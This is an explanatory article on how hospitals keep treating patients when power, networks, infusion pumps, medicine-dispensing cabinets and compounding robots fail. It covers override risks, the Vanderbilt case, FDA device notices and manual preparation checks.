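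Continuing an operation makes sense when it is nearly done, the essential equipment runs on batteries, or stopping would be more dangerous. When a fire destroyed one hospital's generators, surgeons finished three nearly complete operations by flashlight, using portable suction and battery-powered tools. In another case, the team could not safely stop at once because a heart-lung machine was circulating the patient's blood. Staff turned its pump by hand, which is so exhausting that others need to be available to take over.

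Pausing an operation makes sense when the patient is stable and the fault may clear soon. During a regional power cut, probably caused by Hurricane Hugo, flashlights were too dim for a surgical team to continue an abdominal operation. The team kept the patient anaesthetized and ventilated by hand, then resumed surgery when power returned 45 minutes later. Pausing is a poor choice if the patient is bleeding or if the drugs keeping the patient stable will run out before the fault clears.

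Simplifying means finding a version of the treatment that needs less equipment. A surgeon can close a wound temporarily, and an intensive care team can stop infusions that the patient doesn't need that hour, which leaves fewer pumps to watch and fewer bags to replace. Sometimes it only means turning the automation off. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* reports that a patient moved during surgery because a misplaced electrode had given false readings to the system controlling rocuronium, a muscle relaxant. Staff took over the dosing by hand, and the patient came to no harm. A simplified treatment gives the patient less than was planned, and sometimes the patient needs a second operation later.

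A patient needs to be transferred when the outage will be long or the hospital has lost something the patient cannot do without. In the 2003 blackout, the team suspended a complex jaw and face operation, kept the patient's breathing tube in place, and finished the next day in a building with generator power. Moving a patient is risky because it requires portable oxygen, charged pumps, an escort and a destination that is still working. During a cyberattack, that destination may be far away. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from rural attacked hospitals than from urban ones.

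Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. Two of the seven power failures in the APSF Newsletter ended within 15 minutes, three lasted between 30 and 53 minutes, and two went on for days or longer. These cases are unusual, because a generator normally restores power in about 10 seconds and nobody writes a report. But in two of the seven, the generator started and then failed, after about 3 and 15 minutes, so a surgeon should not begin a difficult step as soon as the lights come back. It also helps to agree on when to reconsider, so that a ten-minute pause does not become an hour.

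The APSF summaries describe what staff did but include little information about how the patients fared later, so they cannot show which choice was best. Evidence on training is also limited. In *Power Outage* (Johnson, Rajabaliev and colleagues, 2025), 22 trainee anaesthetists took part in a simulated outage that ended with them and the surgeon agreeing where to take the patient. The trainees' confidence in making that plan rose by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, the smallest gain among the three skills they rated. They gave both their "before" and "after" ratings after the session, and nobody measured their performance.

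### What a smart pump does in an outage

A smart pump can lose its network connection, mains power or drug library, and each loss affects the patient differently. BD's Alaris pumps are a useful example because their manuals are detailed. Each pump has a control unit with up to four pumping modules attached.

If the wireless network fails, the pump still works and the nurse programs it by hand, according to BD's US user manual (2021). The drug library is stored in the control unit, so the dose limits remain available. The Alaris GH syringe pump also gives its dose alerts without a connection. However, the ordered rate no longer transfers from the patient's record, which removes a protection against typing errors. *Guideline Summary Smart Infusion Pump Safety*, NursingCenter's summary of ISMP's 2020 guidelines, calls for downtime procedures for pumps linked to the record.

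A pump's stored library can also be out of date. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended patient safety risks* describes a study in which pumps gave no alert in two cases involving high-risk medicines because wireless updates were slow. Neither patient was harmed.

When mains power fails, the pump switches to its battery automatically. According to BD, a new, fully charged battery runs one module for 6 hours or four modules for 3 hours at 25 mL an hour, but four modules for only 1 hour at 999 mL an hour. An older battery may not last as long. Holland and colleagues found that the pumps delivered the same volume on battery as on mains, and that they stopped within minutes of the battery failure warning.

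In operating rooms, Alaris pumps can run in an anaesthesia mode that lets the user override every dose limit. Unplugging the pump ends this mode. BD states that running infusions continue at their current rate. However, some limits can no longer be overridden, so an anaesthetist may be unable to raise a dose beyond them. The screen shows a message that the mode has ended, but it is easy to miss in a dark room.

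If the library is unavailable or does not contain the drug, the nurse can use a mode that BD calls "No Guardrails Basic Infusion". This mode has no dose limits, so the pump will deliver a tenfold overdose if one is programmed. BD notes that clinicians typically use the mode for unlisted medicines and in emergencies.

Internal faults are less predictable. BD's *User Manual Addendum for Alaris System* (2019) describes a system error in which an alarm sounds and cannot be silenced, while the modules keep infusing as programmed. The nurse cannot change the rate without moving the infusion to another control unit. According to UNC School of Medicine's *Medfusion 400 Issues Interventions* (2022), a false system failure alarm on the Medfusion syringe pump stops every active infusion. UNC also warns that heavy wireless traffic can set off an unexpected battery alarm, so a network problem may look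 like a power problem.

A nurse cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the drug is still flowing. She has to check the pump and the patient, and for a drug like norepinephrine she needs a spare pump nearby.

### Calculating an infusion by hand

For example, an 80 kg adult might need norepinephrine (noradrenaline in Britain) at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, from a bag containing 4 mg in 250 mL.

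- Dose per minute: 0.1 × 80 = 8 micrograms
- Dose per hour: 8 × 60 = 480 micrograms
- Concentration: 4 mg is 4,000 micrograms, and 4,000 ÷ 250 = 16 micrograms per mL
- Pump rate: 480 ÷ 16 = 30 mL an hour
- Time until a full bag is empty: 250 ÷ 30 = about 8 hours 20 minutes

A pump on battery may therefore stop before the bag is empty.

A missed decimal point or an extra zero is enough to cause a tenfold error. If the doctor writes ".1" on a paper order and the nurse misses the decimal point, she calculates for 1 microgram per kilogram per minute and gets 300 mL an hour instead of 30. She can also calculate 30 correctly and press the zero twice. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* attributes tenfold pump overdoses to double key presses and decimal points that fail to register. A rate of 300 mL an hour is ordinary for plain fluid, so it does not look absurd on the screen.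 With this bag, it could drive the patient's blood pressure dangerously high, while the opposite error, 3 mL an hour, could let it collapse.

In an independent double check, two clinicians work separately and then compare results. The second nurse gets the order, the patient's weight and the bag, but not the first nurse's answer. She calculates 30, sees that the first nurse got 300, and they stop to find out why. If the first nurse had asked, "I make it 300, do you agree?", the second might have followed the same reasoning to the same mistake. They also have to check the number on the pump, because a nurse can calculate correctly and then press a key twice when entering the result.

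Staff can also check the flow rate by how quickly the bag empties. At 300 mL an hour, a bag that should last all shift would be empty in 50 minutes. The FDA suggests a time strip, a label marked with the level the fluid should reach at each hour. After 15 minutes the bag should have lost 7.5 mL, so a loss of 75 mL would be obvious.

Two people can still make the same error if they start from the same wrong number. An 80 kg patient weighs 176 pounds, and if somebody has written "176 kg" on the chart, both nurses will do the arithmetic correctly and get the same wrong rate, 66 mL an hour. One of them should confirm the weight from another source or judge whether it looks right for the patient.

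The FDA recommends the double check for high-risk medicines, including insulin, heparin and drugs that raise blood pressure, but gives no figure for how many errors it catches. The check takes a second clinician away from other work, so a short-staffed unit should save it for high-risk medicines. A printed table of rates for the standard bag removes most of the arithmetic. For an 80 kg patient, each 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute adds 3 mL an hour, so a dose of 0.05 runs at 15 mL an hour and a dose of 0.2 runs at 60.

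### Spoken orders and identity checks

Without an ordering screen, doctors give more of their urgent orders aloud. To guard against mishearing, the nurse writes the order down, reads back the drug, dose, units, route and rate, and waits for the doctor to confirm before giving anything. Saying digits separately ("one five" or "five zero") keeps 15 from being heard as 50. Somebody should also ask about allergies aloud, because neither the software nor the pharmacist has checked the order.

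Read-back shows that the nurse heard the order, but not that she picked up the right vial. In the heart catheterization where a nurse picked up Levophed instead of Lopressor, she could have read the order back correctly and still made the same mistake. Reading the drug name aloud from the vial closes most of this gap.

When the wristband scanner is down, staff go back to checking two identifiers, usually the full name and date of birth, against the paper order. A bed number is not a reliable identifier because patients move. A confused or frightened patient may say yes to "Are you Mrs Lee?", so it is safer to ask "What is your name and date of birth?" AMC PSO warns against leading questions for this reason and thinks that reliance on electronic checks may have weakened staff's skill at checking identity verbally. If the patient is unconscious, one person can read the wristband aloud while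 another follows on the order.

Read-back and two-identifier checks are long-standing habits that make obvious sense, but people are also tempted to skip them during an outage. AMC PSO describes a unit where the label printer was down and staff sent unlabeled blood tubes to the laboratory in a bag with one handwritten label. The laboratory reported results for the wrong patient. A nurse caught the mistake only because he realized nobody had taken blood from that patient.

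## Getting medicines when dispensing cabinets fail

Most wards keep vials of medicine in dispensing cabinets, so a cabinet failure can stop nurses from getting them. Health PEI, which runs the public hospitals in Prince Edward Island, Canada, lists what staff should do when a cabinet fails in its *ADC Failure Procedures*. The procedure covers one model, BD's Pyxis MedStation ES.

### Health PEI's procedure, fault by fault

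The smallest fault is a drawer or pocket that won't open. The nurse selects it from a list of failed spaces on the cabinet's screen and follows the instructions, which include clearing any obstruction. If this doesn't work, she calls the pharmacy. If the pharmacy is closed, she marks the drawer or pocket as failed and calls BD. BD may ask her to restart the cabinet, which takes about five minutes. No drawer can be used during the restart, so she should first take out anything a patient is about to need.

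If the fingerprint reader fails, staff can log in with a password if they still remember it. In April 2026, BD warned hospitals that the readers could get hot enough to cause a mild burn and asked them to plan for working without the readers, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis MedStation 4000* (2026).

In a power cut, a cabinet plugged into an emergency socket should keep working. Staff move any other cabinet to an emergency socket until the power returns. When engineers plan to shut down the emergency supply, staff move the plugs to ordinary sockets and put them back afterwards. If they forget, the mistake may go unnoticed until the next power cut.

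The cabinet's fridge sounds an alarm if it gets warmer than 8°C or colder than 2°C. A nurse can silence the alarm for 15 minutes while checking the door and plug. If the alarm continues, the nurse asks the pharmacy whether to wait for the temperature to recover or to move the medicines to a working fridge.

When the connection to the patient record fails, the cabinet keeps working with the patients and orders it already has. A symbol appears at the top of the home screen, and a different one appears if nothing has arrived for an unusually long time. Staff who know these symbols are more likely to notice a fault that is otherwise easy to miss.

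If one cabinet fails, nurses use a search function to find another nearby that stocks the medicine. If none does and a patient needs it immediately, they call the pharmacy, or the nursing supervisor after hours. They store the medicines they collect in a locked cart or cupboard, with a separate bin for each patient.

If every cabinet in an area fails, the pharmacy supplies each dose that staff cannot get from a nearby working cabinet. Staff keep controlled drugs such as morphine in a locked drawer and track the stock on paper. At night, the nursing supervisor calls the on-call pharmacist. Supplying doses this way is close to the patient-by-patient system that cabinets replaced, but the pharmacy has to set it up without warning and may no longer have the staff for it.

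Staff may use the emergency keys only when they cannot get the medicine from a nearby cabinet, the pharmacy or any other source, and only after consulting the on-call pharmacist. Whoever unlocks the cabinet stays with it until it is locked again, and staff write every removal on a paper log. The log has columns for the patient, drug, strength, quantity and nurse, but none for the time. A time column would help the next nurse avoid giving a dose too soon.

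Staff also need an inventory report to find a medicine inside an unlocked cabinet. A nurse can print one at the cabinet if the screen still works, or the pharmacy can produce one from the server. If the screen and server are both down, staff could use a recent printout.

Calling the pharmacist, fetching the keys and finding the drawer could easily take 20 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for an antibiotic due within the hour, but a team treating a cardiac arrest needs medicines stored outside the cabinet.

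### The first two hours after a lost connection

Suppose an emergency department's cabinet loses its connection. Nurses can still take out approved medicines for patients who were there before the outage, but the cabinet no longer receives changes to orders. If a doctor then stops heparin, a blood thinner, for one of these patients because the patient is bleeding, the cabinet will still let nurses take it out. Nurses therefore have to check the current paper order before every removal.

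At minute 10 an ambulance brings in a woman having a prolonged seizure. She is not on the cabinet's list, so a nurse adds her as a temporary patient. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis Products* (2025) mentions that hospital administrators can give selected staff permission to do this, so the department needs at least one person with that permission on every shift. The temporary entry has no reviewed orders, so the nurse asks about allergies and uses the override to take out lorazepam, which stops seizures.

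Override normally covers only medicines on a list the hospital has approved for emergencies. In this example, the list includes lorazepam. At minute 20 the woman is still convulsing, and the doctor orders levetiracetam, another seizure drug. The cabinet contains vials of it, but the nurse cannot take them out because levetiracetam is not on the list. The hospital left it off because a pharmacist can usually review an order within minutes.

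Critical override is a cabinet setting for outages that lets users remove, without a reviewed order, any medicine they are permitted to access. Under Health PEI's procedure, the cabinet switches to it automatically after at most two hours without a connection. In the worst case, staff cannot get the levetiracetam from the cabinet until minute 120, 100 minutes after the doctor ordered it.

| Medicine | Before critical override | After critical override |
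|---|---|---|
| Approved before minute 0 | Available for that patient, even if a doctor has since stopped it | No change |
| On the override list | Available for anyone, including a temporary patient | No change |
| In the cabinet, not on the list, ordered after minute 0 | Out of reach | Available to staff with access to that medicine |
| Not in the cabinet | From another cabinet or the pharmacy | No change |

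The medicines in the third row depend on each hospital's list, but might include an insulin infusion or the first antibiotic for a patient with sepsis. Patients who were in the department before the failure can also be affected, because the cabinet has no record of anything a doctor orders for them after minute 0.

A neighbouring cabinet will help only if a single cabinet has lost its network connection, which Health PEI says is frequently caused by an unplugged or damaged cable. If the whole hospital is disconnected, the same restrictions apply at the neighbouring cabinet.

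The pharmacy can also switch on critical override early, either at the cabinet or from the server. Health PEI's pharmacy staff do this before planned downtime and when they expect a long outage. At minute 10, nobody knows how long this outage will last. A hospital could decide in advance that the pharmacy will switch on critical override for its emergency and intensive care cabinets after 15 minutes, however long the outage is expected to last. The levetiracetam would then be available when the doctor ordered it at minute 20. At night, this works only if the on-call pharmacist can access the server or someone on site has permission to change the setting.

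Separate emergency stock closes the gap without changing any setting. In November 2025, BD advised hospitals to keep a duplicate supply of all life-sustaining medicines near the cabinet and a "code box" or crash cart of emergency medicines outside automated storage, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis Medstation* (2025). A box containing levetiracetam would have served this patient at minute 20 and would have worked equally well if the cabinet had failed, though someone has to restock it and check the expiry dates.

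When the connection returns, staff restart the cabinet and return the critical override setting to normal. If nobody resets it, nurses can keep taking out unreviewed medicines after the outage. New orders may appear slowly while the system works through its queue. A pharmacist later matches the temporary patient records with the real ones.

### Cabinet faults in the FDA's records

BD has issued several notices about Pyxis faults that could delay access to medicines. Notices in February 2023 and January 2024 concerned drawers and doors that failed, and BD issued them because complaints had risen, according to an FDA record. In June 2024, BD told customers that a software patch could prevent users from opening the dispensing program, according to the FDA. A similar problem with patches led to another notice in May 2025, covering 6,332 devices. A November 2025 notice covered 53,669 devices and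 concerned an update to the drawers' built-in software that could make the drawers fail.

The patches and the drawer update were meant to maintain the cabinets. If a hospital updates every cabinet on a floor at once, it risks losing the nearby cabinet that staff are supposed to use first when one fails. Updating the cabinets in stages would reduce that risk.

In December 2025 BD reported that some cabinets were receiving late updates about patients and medicines, including new patients, new orders and changes to existing orders. This resembles the first minutes of the timeline above, except that nobody has declared an outage. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis ES Server* (2026) lists 2,079 affected systems and repeats BD's warning against making clinical decisions from the cabinet's information alone. It lists critical override and device keys as fallbacks, but notes that keys reduce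 the risk only if staff can get them readily.

The widest notice covered 193,067 devices. BD issued it in January 2025 because its labelling gave too little information about delays in access, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis* (2025). The FDA calls these notices recalls, but BD was correcting the cabinets or their instructions, and hospitals mostly kept using the cabinets. The totals count devices covered by a notice, not devices that failed or patients who waited. They also concern a single manufacturer, so they cannot show whether other brands are more reliable.

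In the FDA's warning letter to BD, *Becton, Dickinson, and Company/CareFusion 303, Inc* (2024), inspectors found about 92,083 complaints of delayed medicines after cabinets froze, shut down or malfunctioned, and no evidence that BD had investigated them. In one complaint, a cabinet stopped responding during a cardiac arrest. In another, staff could not remove lorazepam for a patient having a seizure. In a third, a patient woke up during surgery after a cabinet failed to dispense propofol. One complaint reported a death that may have been due to a delay.

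The letter does not give the period these complaints cover or how many times cabinets worked properly, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. No one established that the delay caused the death. However, the complaints do show that cabinets have failed during emergencies in which a few minutes matter most.

### Errors with overrides

Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, analysed 583 reports from Pennsylvania hospitals, submitted in 2013 and 2014, in which an override contributed to a medication error. Of these, 449 (77%) involved overrides of dispensing cabinets. The rest mostly involved warnings that staff had dismissed while ordering or scanning medicines.

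The most common cabinet error was taking out a medicine that nobody had ordered for the patient. In one case, a nurse misread a 2 in a comment about warfarin, a blood thinner, as a 2 mg dose. The pharmacy found the error the next day when it reviewed the list of overrides. The next most common errors were taking out the wrong drug or the wrong form of the right drug. Another nurse took Humalog, a fast-acting insulin, instead of Humulin R, which acts more slowly.

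More than three-quarters of the 583 errors reached the patient, but only two caused harm. About a quarter of the errors involved a high-alert medicine, one that is especially likely to cause serious harm if staff make a mistake with it.

Grissinger left out reports in which an emergency justified the override, so his figures describe overrides that staff could probably have avoided. They cannot show how many patients benefited from quick access. He also did not separate downtime from normal operation. An earlier review that he cites started with overrides rather than errors and found that 11.7% of 470 overrides did not match the written order. This rate better indicates how often something is wrong, although a mismatch may only reflect poor paperwork.

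### The Vanderbilt case

The best-known override error killed a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in December 2017. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* (January 2019) describes the case, drawing on a federal inspection report. The patient had been in intensive care with bleeding in the brain, and her doctor had ordered her transfer to a less intensive unit. She was claustrophobic and about to have a scan, so the doctor ordered a small dose of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam.

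RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who went to fetch it, typed "VE" into the cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet was searching by generic name. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Several clues could have stopped her. The screen displayed a warning that the medicine should be for an urgent order. The vial contained powder, whereas Versed is a liquid, and its cap carried a warning about paralysis. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the label but not the drug name on the front. After giving the injection, she left for another task. About half an hour later, a staff member found the patient without a pulse. The resuscitation team restarted the patient's heart, but she had severe brain damage and died after doctors withdrew life support.

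The override did not save time. According to the report's timings, reproduced on ZDoggMD, a doctor's website, the doctor's order reached the cabinet at 2:47 pm and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. Midazolam had been available under the patient's name for ten minutes when Vaught removed the vecuronium at 2:59.

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless when they charged Vaught with homicide. She later told the state nursing board that a new electronic record system was causing delays at the cabinets and that the hospital had instructed nurses to bypass the delays with overrides, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. Other nurses testified at her trial that they could use overrides this way during the upgrade, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The news site LAist reports at least 20 overrides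 in three days for this patient. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinet problems had ended weeks before the error, according to a University of Florida (2022) summary.

Both accounts could be true, because staff can keep using a workaround out of habit after the original fault is fixed. Hospitals should therefore announce the end of an override period as clearly as its beginning. ECRI has a similar concern about overrides when cabinets are working normally. In AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, it says overrides should be limited to true emergencies and reports that staff too often see them as routine.

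Federal inspectors also faulted the hospital. The *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, notes that hospital policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert medicine but gave no guidance on monitoring patients after a dose. The hospital added monitoring requirements. Monitoring would not have prevented the mix-up, but someone watching the patient could have noticed that she had stopped breathing and ventilated her until the drug wore off.

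KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* reports at least seven similar incidents elsewhere between Vaught's arrest in 2019 and her trial in 2022, in which staff searched with three or fewer letters and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug.

### Restricting overrides without delaying treatment

Critical override makes it easier to take the wrong drug, because it gives staff more drugs to choose from. Long outages prolong the risk. Nurses at Ascension, a US hospital chain, overrode cabinets for weeks after a cyberattack. But requiring a pharmacist to approve every order first is also dangerous. A patient who cannot breathe may need vecuronium or a similar drug so that the team can place a breathing tube, and waiting for approval could kill her. Weant, interviewed in Relias Media's *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk*, acknowledges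 the risk of override but calls it an "essential mechanism" in emergency departments.

Fewer than a quarter of Grissinger's reports came from emergency departments and intensive care units, and general wards were the most common setting. This suggests that hospitals could tighten access on general wards without slowing most emergency treatment. It does not prove that overrides are safer in emergency departments, because Grissinger excluded justified overrides, which probably happen mostly there.

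Hospitals usually compromise by keeping a short override list. ISMP recommends limiting overrides to a few medicines and justifying each one by the patient's situation. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory argued in 2005 that hospitals should have no list, because a list can lead staff to think its medicines are always available without review. Neither policy has any effect once critical override begins, but each user's own access limits still apply, so a hospital can still restrict who can take out paralysing drugs. It can also keep those drugs out of wards that never use them.

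Requiring nurses to type more letters of a drug's name should still help in an outage, because they search on the cabinet itself. In 2019 ISMP proposed a minimum of five letters. A nurse who typed "VERSE" would not have seen vecuronium, although she would still have needed to know that the cabinet listed Versed as midazolam. Five letters are sometimes too few, since "HYDRO" matches both hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and hydroxyzine, which relieves itching. ISMP now describes the five-letter minimum as a useful interim measure and wants searches to require as many letters as it takes to single out one drug in the cabinet.

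A second nurse can check the patient, drug, strength, route and reason before the medicine leaves the cabinet. This check works in any outage, even when staff are using keys. A colleague who knew the order was for Versed and read the vial would probably have caught the error. ISMP reserves the check for selected medicines because no one may be free to do it on a busy night. During a resuscitation, reading back the drug name may have to be enough.

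Wards still need a pharmacist's knowledge of allergies and interactions, which a longer search or a second nurse can't replace. In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a pharmacist noticed that a patient was allergic to the morphine a doctor had just ordered and contacted the doctor, but a nurse had already taken it out by override and given it. A pharmacist at the cabinet would have had a better chance of stopping her. Few hospitals could put a pharmacist on every ward during an outage, so emergency departments and intensive care units should get one first, and other wards can phone. ISMP Canada's *Safe Medication Practices* suggests that hospitals share off-site pharmacists at night, but this is little help in an outage if those pharmacists can see orders only through the failed system.

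Sealed emergency kits come closest to being both fast and safe. ISMP recommends storing paralysing drugs in a sealed box or an intubation kit. The team can open it at once in an emergency, while a nurse looking for a sedative is unlikely to open it by mistake. A kit needs no network, power or approval. But someone has to choose its contents in advance, so it covers common emergencies such as cardiac arrest, seizures and intubation better than unusual ones.

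ISMP gives no figures for how many errors each safeguard would prevent. The most sensible safeguards for downtime are those that still work without the network, which favours kits and second checks over override lists.

There is little guidance on cabinet downtime. ISMP's *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2019) has nine core elements, including override monitoring, stock levels and staff competence, but none is specifically about downtime. In 2007, ISMP Canada advised hospitals to restrict or eliminate the critical override function except during system downtime, but it did not specify how soon to turn it on.

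ISMP also wants hospitals to review overrides every day and follow up any that were inappropriate or have no matching order. After a long outage there could be hundreds, many of them recorded under temporary patient entries. A pharmacist short of time could start with high-alert medicines and patients who are due another dose, because staff may still be able to correct errors in those cases.

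## Preparing injections by hand when compounding automation fails

An override or an emergency kit can get a vial to the bedside, but many injections need mixing first, and hospitals leave most of that work to the pharmacy. Pharmacies automate it mainly with IV workflow software, robots, and pumps that mix intravenous nutrition. Staff can do the same jobs by hand, and in many hospitals they still do. *The State of Sterile Compounding Technology* (2022), published in the trade magazine Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, cites a 2021 US survey in which 36% of facilities used workflow software and 7% used robots. When the automation fails, however, pharmacies that use it lose checks their staff have come to rely on.

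### Checks lost with each system

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency*, compared hand preparation with workflow software at a cancer pharmacy in Toronto. Doses made by hand went through 3 or 4 checks, compared with 6 to 10 for doses made with the software. The table shows the checks for a powdered drug that a technician dissolves and then injects into a bag.

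| Step | Check by hand | Check with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering vials and fluids | Technician reads the labels | Two barcode scans, and technician reads the labels |
| Measuring liquid to dissolve the powder | Pharmacist looks at the syringe by video | Weight |
| Injecting that liquid into the vial | None | Weight |
| Removing fluid from the bag to make room | None | Weight |
| Measuring the drug | Pharmacist looks at the syringe by video | Weight |
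| Injecting the drug into the bag | None | Weight |
| Releasing the dose | Pharmacist inspects it | Pharmacist inspects it and the photographs |

Three of the seven steps have no check when done by hand, because nobody can tell exactly how much clear liquid has gone into a bag or vial by looking at it. An error in dissolving the powder can reach several patients if they share a vial.

Fan and colleagues recorded a wrong amount of drug in the syringe in 5 of 1,350 doses (0.4%) prepared by hand and 18 of 1,565 doses (1.2%) prepared with the software. The software also flagged 11 doses in which the technician had injected 5% to 15% too little, an error that staff working by hand could not detect. The researchers counted only errors that staff or the software detected, so the lower rate for hand preparation probably reflects missed errors.

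Losing the barcode scan can matter more than losing the scale. According to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, vials of the cancer drug docetaxel at 20 mg/mL got mixed in with the usual 10 mg/mL stock at the University of North Carolina Medical Center. The scan detected the higher concentration, and the software adjusted the instructions. A technician working by hand who drew up the usual volume would have doubled the dose.

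A compounding robot mixes drugs inside an enclosed chamber. *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation* (Shin, Koo and colleagues, 2023) describes machines that identify the drug, draw it up and inject it with mechanical arms, and weigh the product on a built-in scale. If a robot fails but the workflow software still runs, staff can use the software to prepare doses by hand and keep the scanning and weighing steps. However, they lose the enclosure, which helps prevent contamination of the drug and staff exposure to it.

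The nutrition pumps make bags for patients who cannot absorb enough food through the gut. The larger models draw on up to 24 ingredients, scan each one and weigh the finished bag. ISMP also wants their software to warn about high doses, block extreme ones and flag ingredients that react with each other. Making these bags is the hardest of the three jobs to take over by hand. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an intelligent weight verification management system*, note that an order can contain 4 to 14 medicines, and that newborns need only part of a vial of nearly every one. Staff also need a written sequence for adding the ingredients, because the wrong sequence can make solid particles form in the bag.

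### Robot and hand preparation compared

Shin and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of robots that prepare cancer drugs. Only two compared the robot's accuracy with hand preparation, and the robot was more accurate in both. In one, by Seger's team, 12.5% of doses made by hand were inaccurate (23 of 184), compared with 0.9% of those made by robot (1 of 110). But the review *Computer programs used in the field of hospital pharmacy* reports that serious medication errors were about equally common, at 9 in 1,421 by hand and 7 in 972 by robot, and a robot that measures more accurately than a person may still fill a wrong order.

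Nor are robots always accurate. In studies without a comparison group, between 2.1% and 16.75% of robot-made doses were more than 5% off target.

Careful hand preparation can be nearly as accurate as a robot. In *Performance evaluation of the compounding robot, APOTECAchemo, for injectable anticancer drugs*, Iwamoto, Morikawa and colleagues (2017) had four pharmacists at a Japanese hospital make 20 bags each of two drugs by both methods. Average errors were small, at 0.83% by robot and 1.20% by hand for fluorouracil, and 0.52% and 1.70% for cyclophosphamide. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which up to 23% of hand-made doses were off by more than 10%. The Japanese pharmacists were making a short series for a test, so their results probably show hand preparation at its best, and staff in a crowded cleanroom during an outage are likely to be less accurate.

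Contamination can mean drug residue, which endangers the staff who touch it, or microbes, which endanger the patient. When Shin and colleagues pooled four studies, the odds of finding drug residue on the outside of a bag were 82% lower with a robot (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%). Work surfaces seemed more contaminated when robots were used, but that estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

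In *Exploring the occupational protection potential of an intravenous compounding robot*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) took wipe samples from gloves and bags at a Chinese hospital for three days. The highest reading for fluorouracil on gloves was 834 nanograms per square centimetre after hand preparation and 0.06 after robotic preparation. However, the highest reading for cyclophosphamide on bags came after robotic preparation. With three samples per spot, a single spill can determine the result. The study's survey is more useful in an outage because it found that only 45.5% of nurses always wore gloves when giving these drugs. If the pharmacy switches to hand preparation, it should tell the wards that the bags may carry more residue than usual.

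The evidence that robots reduce microbial contamination is weaker. They should reduce it, because people are the main source of microbial contamination in compounding, which is why pharmacies periodically test each person's sterile technique. But the three microbial studies that Shin and colleagues found measured contamination in robotic work, and the review has no pooled comparison with hand preparation.

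### Reported failures

There are few published reports of compounding equipment breaking down. In one of the clearest, *Improving the Efficiency of the Intravenous Medicine Preparation Pathway*, Umpleby, Hex and colleagues (2026) recorded nine occasions when the workflow software at Watford General Hospital in England lost its signal, over about eight weeks and 345 preparations. Staff logged out and in again, lost no data and did not have to repeat any steps, so the only effect was delay. Shin and colleagues cite a study of robots by Yaniv's team in which mechanical problems were the most common cause of failed doses. Neither study tracked whether late doses harmed patients.

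Nutrition compounders have a longer public record because the FDA publishes manufacturers' notices. In December 2023, Baxter warned that a software error in its ExactaMix Pro compounders could add too much of an ingredient, according to an FDA record. The error was in a feature that uses up overfill, the small surplus manufacturers put in each container. According to FDAnews' *Baxter ExactaMix Recalled for Over-Delivery of Ingredients Due to Software Error*, the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, although Baxter (2024) knew of no injuries. A 2014 notice in the FDA's records described a fault in an older model, in which the software skipped a flush of the tubing if staff changed one of the settings, and the previous fluid could run into the next bag.

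Both failures were silent because the compounder kept working. Weighing the bag might reveal a large surplus of one ingredient but would probably miss a small amount of the wrong fluid, because many of these fluids have similar densities.

Some of the worst reported errors began with data entry mistakes. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Safe Parenteral Nutrition Prescribing and Order Review* describes the deaths of two infants. In one case, somebody entered a calcium dose of 982 mg in the sodium field, so the order called for 982 milliequivalents of sodium instead of 14.7. In the other, a pharmacist chose milligrams instead of micrograms for zinc, which resulted in a 1,000-fold overdose.

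Mistakes like these become more likely when the link between the patient record and the compounder fails, because staff then have to retype every order. A compounder that has lost its link may therefore be more dangerous than one that has stopped working. ISMP asks for an independent double check of each retyped order and for separate dose limits for adults, children and newborns, since an adult limit could allow a dose that would kill a baby. If a fault disables those limits, the pharmacist has to compare the dose of every ingredient with a printed range.

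### From the half-made bag to the next dose

ISMP says a pharmacy's downtime procedures should cover backup equipment, records and labels, and state when staff should switch to working by hand. It leaves the order of work to each pharmacy. *ASHP Guidelines on the Safe Use of Automated Compounding Devices* (Iredell, Mourad and Nickman, 2022), written for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, likewise calls for processes that support proper use in both urgent and regular situations. Neither body offers evidence from real outages that one sequence works better than another. The sequence below starts with the half-made bag because someone could mistake it for a finished one.

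Suppose the software stops while a technician is adding norepinephrine to a bag. She puts the bag, the syringe and every vial she used into one bin, and labels the bin with the time and "do not use". The vials have to stay with the bag because they help show what went into it.

A pharmacist then works out what the technician had added to the bag. The software's log may hold the weights and photographs up to the last completed step, if staff can open it. Otherwise the pharmacist relies on the liquid left in the vials and syringe, and on the technician's account. Weighing the bag shows how much liquid was added, but not which liquid.

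If the evidence leaves any doubt, the pharmacist discards the bag, because a wasted bag of norepinephrine is a small loss compared with a double dose. When a robot stops partway through a batch, the doses take more sorting. If it stopped on dose 31 of 60, for example, the pharmacist discards that dose but may be able to release the first 30, provided that each has a label and a recorded weight and the number of empty vials is consistent with the number of doses prepared.

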